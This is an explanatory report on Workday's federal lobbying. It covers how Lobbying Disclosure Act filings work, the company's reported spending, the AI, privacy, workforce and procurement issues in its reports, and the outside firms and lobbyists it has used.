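# Workday's federal lobbying: what it spends, on which issues and through whom

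## How federal lobbying is disclosed and what Workday reports spending

Workday, Inc., based in Pleasanton, California, sells cloud software for human resources and finance, including AI tools that employers use in hiring. Federal rules on AI and privacy affect how its products may use applicants' and employees' data, and procurement rules affect how federal agencies can buy those products. The company is pursuing those agencies as customers, and Workday (2025) put the productivity lost to outdated federal human resources systems at nearly $1 billion a year.

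The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a 1995 law, requires lobbyists and their employers to register with Congress and report on their lobbying every quarter. Workday's own registration took effect on August 20, 2018. For the first quarter of 2026, the company reported $300,000 in federal lobbying expenses.

### Who must register, and when reports are due

The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House of Representatives receive the filings and issue joint instructions for them. The instructions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) are dated February 28, 2025, and do not have the force of law. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia enforces the act.

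Whether an organization must register depends on what its employees do and how much it spends. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication with a "covered official" on the client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the most senior agency officials, certain political appointees and high-ranking military officers. Lobbying activities include both the contacts and the planning and research behind them.

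When a company sells to the government, its sales meetings with career civil servants are usually not lobbying contacts, because most of those employees are not covered officials. Technical discussions required by an existing contract do not count either, even with a covered official. Trying to influence a covered official over the award of a new contract does count.

An organization with at least one lobbyist on its staff must register if its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter, or if it expects them to. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter for lobbying. Both thresholds are adjusted for consumer prices every four years. They rose in January 2025 from $14,000 and $3,000, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). The increase doesn't affect Workday's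 own duty to file, because the $300,000 it reports is almost 19 times the threshold. It could matter only for a very small contract with an outside firm.

Registration is due within 45 days. The organization that files is the registrant, and the party it represents is the client; a company with its own lobbyists is both. The registrant must then file a quarterly report on Form LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter, so reports are due on April 20, July 20, October 20 and January 20, or the next business day. Workday's *Lobbying Report* (2024), for the first quarter of that year, was signed on Monday, April 22, because April 20 fell on a Saturday. Congress's filing offices cannot grant extensions, and a registrant must keep filing, even for quarters without lobbying, until it ends its registration.

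### What the reported amount contains

A lobbying firm's report gives its income from one client, while a company with its own lobbyists files an in-house report of its expenses. Both amounts are good-faith estimates. Filers only tick a box for amounts below $5,000 and round larger amounts to the nearest $10,000. Rounding hardly affects Workday's own figures. A reported $300,000 means between $295,000 and $305,000, and the error over a year cannot exceed $20,000. Rounding matters much more for a small outside contract, where a reported $10,000 can mean anything from $5,000 to almost $15,000.

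In-house filers also choose an accounting method, so two companies that do the same work can report different totals. Method A uses the LDA's definitions. Method B (for charities) and Method C (for businesses and trade associations) use the tax code's definitions, which include lobbying of state governments and campaigns to mobilize the public but cover fewer executive branch officials. A filer that uses the tax definitions may not subtract the state and public-campaign spending, and must use those definitions for the whole calendar year.

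Workday marked Method A on its report for the first quarter of 2026, so the $300,000 it reported should exclude money spent on lobbying state legislatures. But if employees who work on state policy help prepare material for federal lobbying, the cost of their time belongs in the federal total.

Under Method A, the company counts lobbying-related salaries, office overhead and payments to vendors. It must include the time that employees who are not lobbyists spend on this work. In an example from the U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a defense contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to meet a covered official about renewing a contract. The executive spends too little time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist, but the company still reports the cost of the plane ticket, a share of the executive's salary and the time of the research assistant who wrote the talking points.

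Filers have considerable freedom in how they estimate their lobbying spending. A company may ask its staff to track the share of their time that goes to lobbying, or it may report the entire budget of its Washington office plus any lobbying costs outside that budget. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization that compiled lobbying records, warns that some filers also include spending that does not belong in the reports, such as state lobbying or other legal work.

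### Why adding the outside firms counts money twice

Many companies hire lobbying firms in addition to their own staff, and each firm files its own LD-2 report for the client. For a company like Workday, adding a firm's reported income to the company's reported expenses would normally count the same money twice. The Secretary and the Clerk interpret the LDA to require that a company's in-house total include all payments to outside lobbying firms, whether or not those firms file their own reports. They therefore say that the company's figure should be greater than the fees its outside firm reports.

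Adding a client's lobbying report to its outside firm's report counts the firm's fees twice, as an example in the guidance shows. A trade association spends $10,000 on lobbying by its own employees and pays $7,000 to an outside firm. It would report its $17,000 in expenses as $20,000 after rounding, and the firm would report its $7,000 as $10,000. The two reports would add up to $30,000, although the association spent $17,000.

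A company must also find out what part of its trade association dues pays for lobbying and include that part in its total for the quarter in which it pays the dues. Its in-house reports give this total but list only its own lobbyists. Outside firms list their lobbyists in their own reports, which show whom the company hired.

The word "normally" is necessary because the form has no separate lines for staff, outside firms and dues. If a company wrongly left out a firm's fees, a reader could detect it only if those fees exceeded the company's whole total.

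Websites that republish the filings do not always distinguish outside firms' income from a company's own totals. Quiver Quantitative, a data service for investors, announced "$50,000 of WORKDAY INC. lobbying" for the fourth quarter of 2025. The listed issues concern only "software as a service", and a U.S. Senate record shows an outside firm describing its work for Workday with the same phrase. Quiver Quantitative had earlier announced $30,000 for the second quarter, on a narrow set of matters involving the Department of Agriculture. Both amounts are probably outside firms' income, in which case Workday's in-house totals should already include them.

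### Workday's in-house expenses by quarter

An outside firm reported $10,000 a quarter for federal lobbying on Workday's behalf from mid-2015 to the end of 2016. Workday's in-house reports begin in 2018. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Workday, Inc* links the in-house reports to bills from 2017 through 2023.

Workday spent $4,920,000 on federal lobbying from 2020 through 2023, according to a shareholder who wanted the company to disclose more. This is the only figure that spans several years. It appears in the supporting statement for a proposal that the shareholder later withdrew. PRI's *Worker Driven Social Responsibility Impact Report at Workday, Inc*, an entry in an investor network's database, reproduces the proposal.

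In the table below, "gap" means that there is no confirmed amount. It does not mean zero.

| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Before registration | Before registration | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 2019 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 2020–2023 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | $4,920,000 for the four years together (PRI) |
| 2024 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
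| 2025 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 2026 | $300,000 | Gap | Gap | Not yet due | Incomplete |

Workday's *Public Policy Advocacy Report* for 2025 links to all four quarterly filings but does not include the amounts, so the gaps for that year do not mean that Workday failed to report. The company signed its report for the second quarter of 2026 on July 20, the day it was due. The deadline for the third quarter was October 20.

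The shareholder's figure averages $1.23 million a year, or $307,500 a quarter. That is close to the $300,000 figure for early 2026 and suggests that Workday spends somewhat more than $1 million on federal lobbying in a typical year. The proposal gives no source for the figure and no yearly breakdown to show whether spending rose or fell. If the shareholder added outside firms' income to Workday's own reports, the figure is too high.

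### How amendments inflate a total

A company that finds a mistake in a quarterly report can file the whole report again as an amendment by checking a box on line 9 of the form. The amended report replaces the original, so its amount is the one to use. Adding both amounts would count the same quarter twice, even if the amendment only corrected a lobbyist's name.

Congress.wiki, a site that aggregates lobbying filings, puts Workday's spending at "about $2.1 million across six filings", the most recent from January 2026. A year has only four quarters. The site's list of filings explains the difference, since it includes two with the labels 1A and 2A, which are amendments to first-quarter and second-quarter reports. January 2026 is also when the report for the last quarter of 2025 fell due. The six filings are therefore most likely the four original reports for 2025 plus two amendments. (The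 list has a seventh entry, another first-quarter report, which appears to be the one for 2026.)

If the site added up all six, its sum was:

Q1 + 1A + Q2 + 2A + Q3 + Q4

The correct sum for the year takes the latest version for each quarter:

1A + 2A + Q3 + Q4

The difference is the amount in the two original reports that Workday replaced. If all six filings gave the same amount, each would be $350,000, the correct total for the year would be $1.4 million, and the published total would be 50% too high. The real amounts may well differ from one another, so $1.4 million does not belong in the table. But if the six filings are the ones for 2025, Workday's total for that year was well below $2.1 million.

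To calculate the annual total correctly, one starts with the filings in which Workday is both registrant and client, which excludes the outside firms. One sorts these by the quarter they cover rather than the filing date, because a company may file an amendment months later, then adds the amounts from the most recent version for each of the four quarters. Using only the original reports would also avoid double counting, but the total would be wrong if an amendment changed an amount.

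### Why no dollar figure exists for AI or privacy

An LD-2 report gives a single amount for the quarter. The rest of the form has a separate page for each general issue code, a three-letter label such as CPI (computer industry) or SCI (science and technology). On each page the filer describes the specific issues, selects the parts of government its lobbyists contacted and names the lobbyists. These pages have no field for money, so Workday's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists six codes without an amount for any of them. The LDA does not require a company to calculate what it spent on each issue.

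Some sites estimate how much was spent on each issue. Congress.wiki divides the amount in each filing equally among the issue codes it lists. Workday's report for the first quarter of 2026 had six codes, so this method assigns $50,000 to each. AI appears on the pages for two of them, CPI and SCI, so it would receive $100,000 if both pages were counted in full. But the CPI page also covers IT modernization, meaning the replacement of old government computer systems, often with cloud software of the kind Workday sells. The SCI page covers AI, privacy and four other subjects. Dividing the money equally again within each page gives AI $25,000 from CPI and $8,333 from SCI.

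| Way of assigning the $300,000 | AI | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole report if it mentions the subject | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Divide equally by code and count every code that mentions the subject | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Divide equally by code, then equally among the subjects on each page | $33,333 | $8,333 |

All of these numbers come from the same report, and none of them measures what Workday spent on AI or privacy. They assume equal effort, and the filing contains no evidence for that. Under that assumption, cybersecurity, which has its own page under the homeland security code with a four-word description, would receive as much money as the entire page on federal budgets and defense business.

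Dividing spending equally among codes also gives different results when the number of codes changes. In the first quarter of 2024 Workday used ten codes, and AI again appeared on two pages. If the company had also spent $300,000 that quarter, equal division would have assigned $60,000 to AI. The apparent increase to $100,000 by 2026 would come entirely from Workday using fewer codes.

Dividing the total by lobbyist does not show how much belongs to each page. The report for early 2026 lists three lobbyists. One of them, Matthew Pincus, is on all six pages, and the form does not record how Pincus divided the time. The total also includes overhead, employees who are not lobbyists, outside firms and association dues, none of which can be assigned to a particular page.

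The same difficulty affects estimates for the whole industry. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million in "AI-related" revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year before. The full amount in a report is a fair measure of AI lobbying if AI is the only subject listed, but otherwise it is only an upper limit. For Workday in the first quarter of 2026, that limit is the full $300,000.

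## The AI, privacy and workforce issues in Workday's reports

Workday's in-house reports don't break down spending by issue, but they show how the subjects of its lobbying have changed. Workday used ten general issue codes in its report for the first quarter of 2024 and six in its report for the first quarter of 2026 (Workday, 2026). It used the same six for the second quarter of 2026. The table summarizes the company's descriptions.

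| Issue code | First quarter 2024 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI (computer industry) | AI, privacy, cybersecurity, cross-border data transfers, data localization, IT modernization; S. 3205 | AI, IT modernization | AI, IT modernization, data privacy; H.R. 8819; Great American AI Act draft |
| SCI (science and technology) | AI, privacy, data localization, cross-border data flows, cybersecurity, IT modernization | Same | Same, plus H.R. 8413 |
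| LBR (labor) | Workforce development, national labor data; H.R. 6655 | Same, plus H.R. 8210 in brackets | National labor data; S. 4382; H.R. 6655; S. 4046/H.R. 8345; Great American AI Act draft |
| GOV (government issues) | IT modernization funding, cybersecurity, cloud security approval (FedRAMP), Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Defense Intelligence Agency; S. 2871 | Same without S. 2871, plus federal procurement | Same as early 2026, plus Defense Department; H.R. 8408 |
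| BUD (budget) | Interior Department funding, National Finance Center, Agriculture, Louisiana delegation | Federal HR and finance services, intelligence agencies, Department of War | Same, plus H.R. 8495 and S. 4784/H.R. 8800 |
| HOM (homeland security) | Cybersecurity | Same | Same |
| TRD (trade) | Cross-border data flows, data localization, privacy, cybersecurity, digital trade | No page | No page |
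| IMM (immigration) | DACA, high-skilled immigration | No page | No page |
| FIN (finance) | Human capital management and data disclosure | No page | No page |
| VET (veterans) | Use of Workday's software by Veterans Affairs, veteran employment | No page | No page |

### How the reports changed between 2024 and 2026

The 2026 reports have no pages for trade, immigration, finance or veterans, but some of those subjects appear under other codes. The science page still lists cross-border data flows and data localization, and the government issues page still lists Veterans Affairs. Immigration no longer appears anywhere, and neither does the finance entry, which probably concerned rules on what companies must tell investors about their workforce.

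Staff turnover may explain part of this. In early 2024 Ciara McCarty was the only lobbyist listed on the immigration and finance pages, and Evangelos Razis was the only one on the trade page. Of the four lobbyists Workday listed in 2024, only Matthew Pincus still appears in the 2026 reports.

Workday named three bills in the first quarter of 2024, one in the first quarter of 2026, and eight bills plus a discussion draft in the second quarter of 2026. The increase within 2026 does not necessarily mean that Workday lobbied more, because every House bill in the second-quarter report except H.R. 6655 was introduced after the first quarter ended. The House numbers bills in order of introduction, and these bills all have higher numbers than the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8210* (2026), which is dated April 6, 2026.

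The list of agencies changed too. In early 2024 Workday reported contacting the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. The report lists the commission only on the computer industry page, where AI is the first subject and the one closest to the commission's work. The form has one list of agencies per page, so the entry does not prove that Workday contacted the commission about AI. ProPublica's compilation shows the EEOC in nine older Workday filings, but neither 2026 report lists it.

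At the time of the 2024 report, Derek Mobley was suing Workday in a California federal court, alleging that its hiring software was more likely to reject applicants who are African American, disabled or over 40. A Workday spokesperson told The Record that the lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, "is without merit". The reports do not link the EEOC contacts to the case.

Workday did not list the EEOC in its reports for the two 2026 quarters, which means it reported no lobbying of the commission's senior officials. It may still have spoken with career staff.

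### AI: a risk framework for agencies and a draft national law

The earliest AI bill that ProPublica links to Workday is the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017, which would have created a federal advisory committee. A second ProPublica page lists a 2018 bill to create a national security commission on AI. Workday's list also includes the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress enacted a version of it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing the risks of AI.

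NIST published that framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide to developing and using AI systems in a trustworthy way. The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (S. 3205), which Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced in November 2023, would have required federal agencies to follow it. Workday named this bill in its report for early 2024.

Workday publicly supported S. 3205. Senator Jerry Moran's *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023) quotes Chandler Morse, Workday's vice president of public policy, welcoming the bill and urging Congress to act. Morse said the bill would direct both agencies and the companies selling them AI to adopt the framework. Five months earlier, Workday's *US AI Policy Paper* (2023) had recommended much the same, but limited the requirement for vendors to "high-risk AI tools".

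Workday also had a commercial reason to support the bill. It had helped develop the framework and was already building it into its own risk management. Requiring every federal AI vendor to use the framework would probably have cost Workday less than it cost competitors that had not started. Microsoft and Okta, which also sell software to the government, endorsed the bill in the same press release.

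AIP's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Representatives Ted Lieu, Zach Nunn and Don Beyer introduced H.R. 8819, a new version of the bill, on May 14, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026) has the same stated purpose as the 2023 bill, and the House sent it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. According to Will's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* (2026), agencies would have to develop guidelines as well as use the framework. Workday named H.R. 8819 in its next report but does not appear to have published a statement on it. It probably supports the bill, since it supported the 2023 version.

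The Great American AI Act is much broader. Eric House (2026) reported in *What HR Needs to Know About the Great American AI Act* that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and a Democratic colleague released it on June 4, 2026. It had no number because it was a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Workday's second-quarter report covers lobbying only through June 30, less than four weeks after the release.

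The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act*, a 269-page draft, opens with the governance of frontier AI (the most advanced models) and the role of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Later parts cover international standards, public data for AI systems and research security. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* notes that most of the debate has been about overriding state AI laws. The firm advises employers to pay more attention to the provisions on layoffs, workers who raise concerns about AI, and federal monitoring of AI's effects on the labor market.

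Workday listed the draft twice, on its computer industry page and on its labor page. The first entry gives only the title. The second includes the draft among several measures cited for "efforts to improve national labor data", so at least part of Workday's lobbying probably concerned the labor market provisions. Neither entry makes clear whether Workday wants Congress to override state AI laws. On its *Public Policy* page, Workday asks for AI regulation that is "effective and workable" and names no US bill.

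These reports don't cover all of Workday's work on AI policy. Josh Lannin, a Workday vice president, testified before a Senate subcommittee in 2023, but testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact.

### Privacy: two attempts at a national law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and many states have passed their own. ProPublica's list for Workday includes the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (H.R. 8152), a 2022 bill that would have set a national standard and overridden many state laws. A House committee approved it that summer, but the full House never voted on it.

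House Republicans tried again on April 21, 2026, when they introduced the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413). It would replace the state consumer privacy laws with a single federal law and largely follow the model most of those states have adopted, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*. It would apply to businesses under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to telecommunications carriers. The bill was still in committee in late August 2026, as LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* shows.

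The main dispute is over how much protection people would lose if the federal law replaced the state ones. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the bill's first hearing that it might override "hundreds" of existing laws. IAPP's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress* also reports Fitzgerald's other objection, that the bill has no data minimization standard, a rule that would limit companies to collecting the data they need. Without one, companies could collect whatever data they liked as long as they gave notice.

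In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Workday listed the SECURE Data Act on the science page and wrote on the computer industry page that it was educating members of Congress about data privacy. On its policy page, Workday calls privacy "a fundamental right" and supports "strong privacy laws", but mentions neither the 2022 bill nor the 2026 one. It is hard to tell from this general support whether Workday favors the SECURE Data Act, because the bill's critics say it is too weak.

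Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that includes Workday, testified at the same hearing, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). She spoke for the association's members collectively, so her testimony may differ from Workday's own position.

All three of Workday's reports also list cross-border data flows (transfers of personal data between countries) and data localization (laws that require companies to keep data inside a country). Both affect Workday because it is a cloud company whose customers have employees in many countries. On its policy page, Workday supports rules that "enable cross-border data transfers that safeguard privacy", but its reports name no bill on the subject. In 2024 these issues were on three pages, and the trade page listed contacts with the Commerce and Justice departments. By 2026 they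 were only on the science page. Older filings in ProPublica's compilation also list the State Department and the U.S. Trade Representative, neither of which appears in the three reports.

### Workforce: training programs and labor data

The Stronger Workforce for America Act appears in all three reports. It would renew and revise the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, the main federal law on job training. The bill has had two versions, with very different levels of support.

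The first version, from the previous Congress, passed the House 378 to 26. Negotiators from both chambers then agreed on a text, but congressional leaders dropped it from a spending package at the end of 2024. Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee, blamed Elon Musk for publicly misrepresenting the agreement, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Slams Republicans for Abandoning Bipartisan Workforce Bill Agreement*.

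Tim Walberg, the committee's Republican chair, introduced the second version as H.R. 8210. It would move some adult education programs from the Department of Education to the Department of Labor, and Democrats complained that this would help dismantle the Department of Education. The committee approved it 19–14 along party lines on April 21, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee* (2026) reported. Workday takes no position on either version on its policy page.

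Workday has been much clearer about the Workforce Data Enhancement Act (S. 4382). Since 2010 the Department of Labor has given states grants to build databases that link people's education and training to their later employment. The bill would make this program permanent, with grants lasting up to three years. It would encourage states to standardize their data and work together, and it would fund research into how AI affects the workforce. Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Marshall Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Support More Workforce Training* (2026) quotes Morse, who called better labor market data "an economic imperative" and the bill "a concrete, near-term step".

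The same data would be useful for Workday's products. Workday says on its policy page that modern labor data "can help power AI-driven skills technologies", which match people to jobs by their skills. The company also has a large private source of such data. It says its software processes nearly one in three US job openings.

The third workforce measure is the Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026 (S. 4046 in the Senate and H.R. 8345 in the House). Workday cites it, like the Great American AI Act, as part of its work on labor data. The company's policy page does not mention the bill.

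### Selling software to the government

Much of each report concerns the federal government as a customer. In early 2024, three of the ten pages (government issues, budget and veterans) dealt mainly with this, and two more (computer industry and science) included IT modernization. In both 2026 reports, two of the six pages dealt mainly with it, and the computer industry and science pages again included IT modernization. The share of pages with at least some of this material therefore rose from half to two-thirds, although page counts are a poor measure of effort.

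The most direct entry was on the 2024 veterans page, where Workday listed opportunities for the Department of Veterans Affairs to use Workday's software. The budget page for that quarter mentions the National Finance Center, an Agriculture Department office in New Orleans that runs payroll for many federal agencies. The center's location probably explains why Workday also reported "engaging with Louisiana Congressional Delegation on procurement matters".

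By 2026 the budget page focused on defense and intelligence instead of civilian agencies. Workday listed work with the intelligence community, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), which was a new contact on that page. On the government issues page, Workday added the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees human resources across the federal civil service.

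In the second quarter of 2026 Workday also named the bills it lobbied on. For the government's "human capital and financial management services", the two kinds of software Workday sells, it listed two bills for fiscal year 2027. These were the Financial Services and General Government appropriations bill (H.R. 8495), which funds agencies including the Office of Personnel Management, and the annual defense authorization bill (S. 4784 and H.R. 8800). For IT modernization funding it cited the Legacy IT Reduction Act (H.R. 8408). In 2024 it had instead cited the Multi-Cloud Innovation and Advancement Act (S. 2871), on the use of several cloud providers together.

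On its policy page, Workday supports helping governments "move beyond legacy systems" but mentions none of these bills. Its advocacy report for 2025 lists public sector IT modernization first among its key issues, ahead of AI governance and privacy. Sustainability is last on that list and is not in any of the three lobbying reports.

### Bill numbers that point to the wrong bill

Bill numbers restart at 1 with each new Congress, every two years, so a number in a lobbying report can lead to the wrong bill if the filer uses an old number or a website links it to the wrong Congress.

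ProPublica's list of bills for Workday includes H.R. 2013, the Climate Change Resiliency Fund for America Act of 2021. In the previous Congress, H.R. 2013 was a privacy bill, according to GovInfo's *Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act* (2019). It would have required the FTC to set rules for companies that handle sensitive personal information. Representative Suzan DelBene reintroduced it in March 2021 as H.R. 1816, according to ProPublica's *Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act*, and that bill is also on Workday's list. Most likely, Workday kept using the old number after the new Congress began, and ProPublica matched it to the climate bill. No other bill on the list concerns climate, although Workday counts sustainability among its priorities and could have lobbied on this one.

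ProPublica's list also links Workday to H.R. 8408, a 2020 bill on aircraft certification, probably because of a typing error. The second ProPublica page instead has H.R. 8048, the State and Local IT Modernization and Cybersecurity Act from the same Congress, which fits Workday's business much better. By coincidence, Workday also gave the number H.R. 8408 in 2026 for the Legacy IT Reduction Act, so a search for the number alone could turn up the aircraft bill again.

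The 2026 reports have a similar problem with H.R. 6655. In the previous Congress, that number belonged to the Stronger Workforce for America Act, and Workday's report for early 2024 used it correctly. In the current Congress, H.R. 6655 is a bill to exempt charities from commodity trading rules (Congressional Record, 2025). Workday's description for the first quarter of 2026 repeats the 2024 wording exactly and adds "(H.R. 8210)" at the end. H.R. 8210 did not exist until six days after that quarter ended, so Workday must have added the number while preparing the report, which it filed on April 20. In the second quarter, when the committee approved H.R. 8210, Workday gave only the old number.

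The simplest explanation is that Workday meant the Republican bill, H.R. 8210, and copied an outdated number. But the entry could also refer to the original H.R. 6655, the earlier bipartisan text, which Democrats wanted to restore that quarter. At the committee's April 21 meeting, Scott proposed replacing the text of H.R. 8210 with that text, and the committee rejected the amendment 18 to 14, according to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8210* (2026).

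## The outside firms and trade associations that lobby for Workday

Workday listed three in-house lobbyists in early 2026 and has hired at least four outside lobbying firms since 2015. It also pays dues to trade associations, which lobby for many companies.

### Workday's own lobbyists

In early 2024 Workday listed four lobbyists: Matthew Pincus, Ciara McCarty, Evangelos Razis and probably John Sampson. By early 2026 only Pincus remained of the four, and John Erick Mitchell II and Charles Ladd had joined him. Most of the turnover probably happened in 2025, because Congress.wiki lists Sampson, McCarty and Razis among lobbyists whose names seem to come from filings for 2025 and early 2026.

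Pincus shared the computer industry and science pages, the two that mention AI, with Mitchell, and the labor, government issues and budget pages with Ladd. Nobody on the team lobbied only on AI, although Workday has posted a job notice on the website of the Public Affairs Council, a professional association, for someone to "lead our federal AI advocacy."

Lobbyists must disclose certain earlier government jobs. Ladd had been a policy assistant at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and an intern for Senator Michael Crapo. Workday left the field for these jobs blank for Pincus and Mitchell in early 2026, but a blank does not mean someone never worked in government. ProPublica found in older filings that Pincus had been a military legislative assistant to Representative John Carney.

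The older filings also list Chandler Morse, the vice president who signs Workday's reports. Morse worked for Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican, in the House and the Senate and became his Senate chief of staff. Two other former Workday lobbyists had worked in Congress: Adelina Cooke for Senator Mark Warner, and Michelle Richardson as a counsel to the House Judiciary Committee.

### Which firms Workday has hired

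As in the spending table, "gap" means that there is no confirmed information.

| Firm | Start | Latest confirmed lobbying | Confirmed fees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APCO Worldwide | July 2015 | Fourth quarter of 2016 | $60,000 | Ended October 2017 |
| Monument Advocacy | January 2017 | Late 2023 or after | Gap | Unknown |
| Adams and Reese | October 2023 | Gap | Gap | Unknown |
| Hilltop Advocacy | February 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Gap | Active in mid-2026 |
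| Invariant (probably for Workday) | Gap | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Gap | Unknown |

Searching for "Workday, Inc." will not find all of these engagements. APCO registered its client as "Workday, Ltd." and Hilltop used "Workday, LLC".

### APCO and Monument: data, privacy and AI policy

APCO Worldwide, a public affairs firm, began lobbying for Workday three years before the company registered its own lobbyists. It reported $10,000 in each of six quarters, according to ProPublica. Because these figures are rounded, the real total could be from $30,000 to almost $90,000.

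APCO lobbied on patent reform, international data transfers, information security and cloud computing. It listed the Protecting Cyber Networks Act and, for a time, the privacy provisions of the Judicial Redress Act. It did not list AI as an issue. It initially contacted Congress and the State and Commerce departments, and later also the White House and the U.S. Trade Representative. APCO reported no lobbying for Workday in 2017 and ended the engagement that October.

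Monument Advocacy seems to have replaced APCO, since Monument's registration for Workday took effect on January 1, 2017, the day after APCO's last paid quarter ended. Monument gave its former name as Monument Policy Group in a *Lobbying Registration* for 2019.

ProPublica's second page for Workday almost certainly describes Monument's work, because it lists C. Stewart Verdery Jr. and the 12 other people who lobbied for another Monument client, the Enterprise Cloud Coalition. The Workday page lists 16 lobbyists, not counting a misspelled duplicate, but they did not all work on the account at the same time.

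The page links Monument to 14 bills, including six measures on AI and the main House privacy bills of 2021 and 2022. Workday's own reports cover 13 of them, counting the one whose number Workday probably mistyped. They omit the 2018 bill to create a national security commission on AI, probably because Workday had not yet registered its own lobbyists. Both lists contain H.R. 2013, the privacy bill number that was probably out of date, which suggests Workday and Monument worked from the same text.

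Workday's staff also lobbied without Monument on some bills, including the Equality Act, two police reform bills from 2020 and the Stronger Workforce for America Act. Monument reported no contact with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for Workday, so Workday's own lobbyists made the contacts listed in its older filings. Monument mostly contacted Congress, the Commerce Department, the White House and the offices that handle technology policy and standards.

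Monument also lobbied the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies. Monument's lobbyists included Julie Dunne, who had run the GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, and Omid Ghaffari-Tabrizi, who had been director of acquisitions at the agency's IT modernization center.

Monument was still lobbying for Workday in November 2023 or later, because the bills it lobbied on for the company include S. 3205, which senators introduced that month. Its fees from Workday are unconfirmed. ProPublica puts Monument's income from the Enterprise Cloud Coalition at about $890,000 since April 2019, but the coalition is a separate client, so that money does not count toward Workday's total.

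### Adams and Reese, Hilltop and probably Invariant

The law firm Adams and Reese's engagement with Workday took effect on October 1, 2023. The firm described Workday's business as software for financial management, human resources and student records. It has an office in Baton Rouge, according to the Louisiana Board of Ethics' *Lobbyist Registration Form* (2026). Its presence in Louisiana may explain why Workday hired it, since the National Finance Center, the federal payroll office that Workday had listed in its own lobbying, is in New Orleans.

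Hilltop Advocacy registered to lobby for Workday in early 2025 and gave "software as a service" as its only issue. Its one listed lobbyist, Erin Siefring, had been chief of staff to Representative Dave Brat and a special assistant at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, according to a U.S. Senate (2025) record.

By mid-2026 Hilltop's descriptions were more specific. Its second-quarter report for Workday lists AI and IT modernization, workforce development and national labor data, and funding for federal IT modernization. Siefring contacted the House, the Senate and the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget and oversees agencies' technology spending.

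Invariant, which a U.S. Senate (2024) record describes as a government relations firm, is harder to link to Workday. Its report for the fourth quarter of 2025, probably filed for Workday, has separate pages on labor data, data privacy, AI and the federal government's "human capital and financial management services". Workday used that last phrase in its own report the next quarter, and in mid-2026 it described its labor and privacy work in nearly the same words as Invariant.

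The similar wording makes Workday the most likely client but does not prove that it is, because two clients can share a description. Monument once described its work for the Enterprise Cloud Coalition in the same words that Workday uses on its science page.

If the client was Workday, Invariant gave it unusually good access to Republicans. Amy Swonger, one of the four lobbyists on the report, worked on legislative affairs in the White House throughout Donald Trump's first term. Joel Richard, another of the four, had been senior counsel to Representative Ted Deutch, a Florida Democrat. The team reported contacting only the House and Senate.

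### Who received the three payments in 2025

Quiver Quantitative reported three Workday lobbying amounts for 2025 without naming the firms. The descriptions suggest which firms received two of them, but neither match is confirmed.

Quiver Quantitative reported $30,000 in second-quarter lobbying on Agriculture Department funding, the National Finance Center and "procurement matters" with Louisiana's members of Congress. Adams and Reese is the most likely recipient because it has an office in Louisiana. The description alone does not identify the firm, because Workday used much the same words in its own report for early 2024.

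The $50,000 for the fourth quarter probably went to Hilltop, since the wording of Quiver Quantitative's entry, "appropriations and policy related to software as a service", matches Hilltop's registration. The entry repeats the phrase four times, perhaps once for each issue page. If Workday's total for that quarter was close to the $300,000 it reported for early 2026, the payment would be about a sixth of it.

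The $20,000 for the third quarter is the hardest to attribute to a firm. Quiver Quantitative lists the subject as "government efficiency issues" relating to AI, software, human resources and finance. Hilltop, Invariant, Monument or a firm not in the table could plausibly have done that work.

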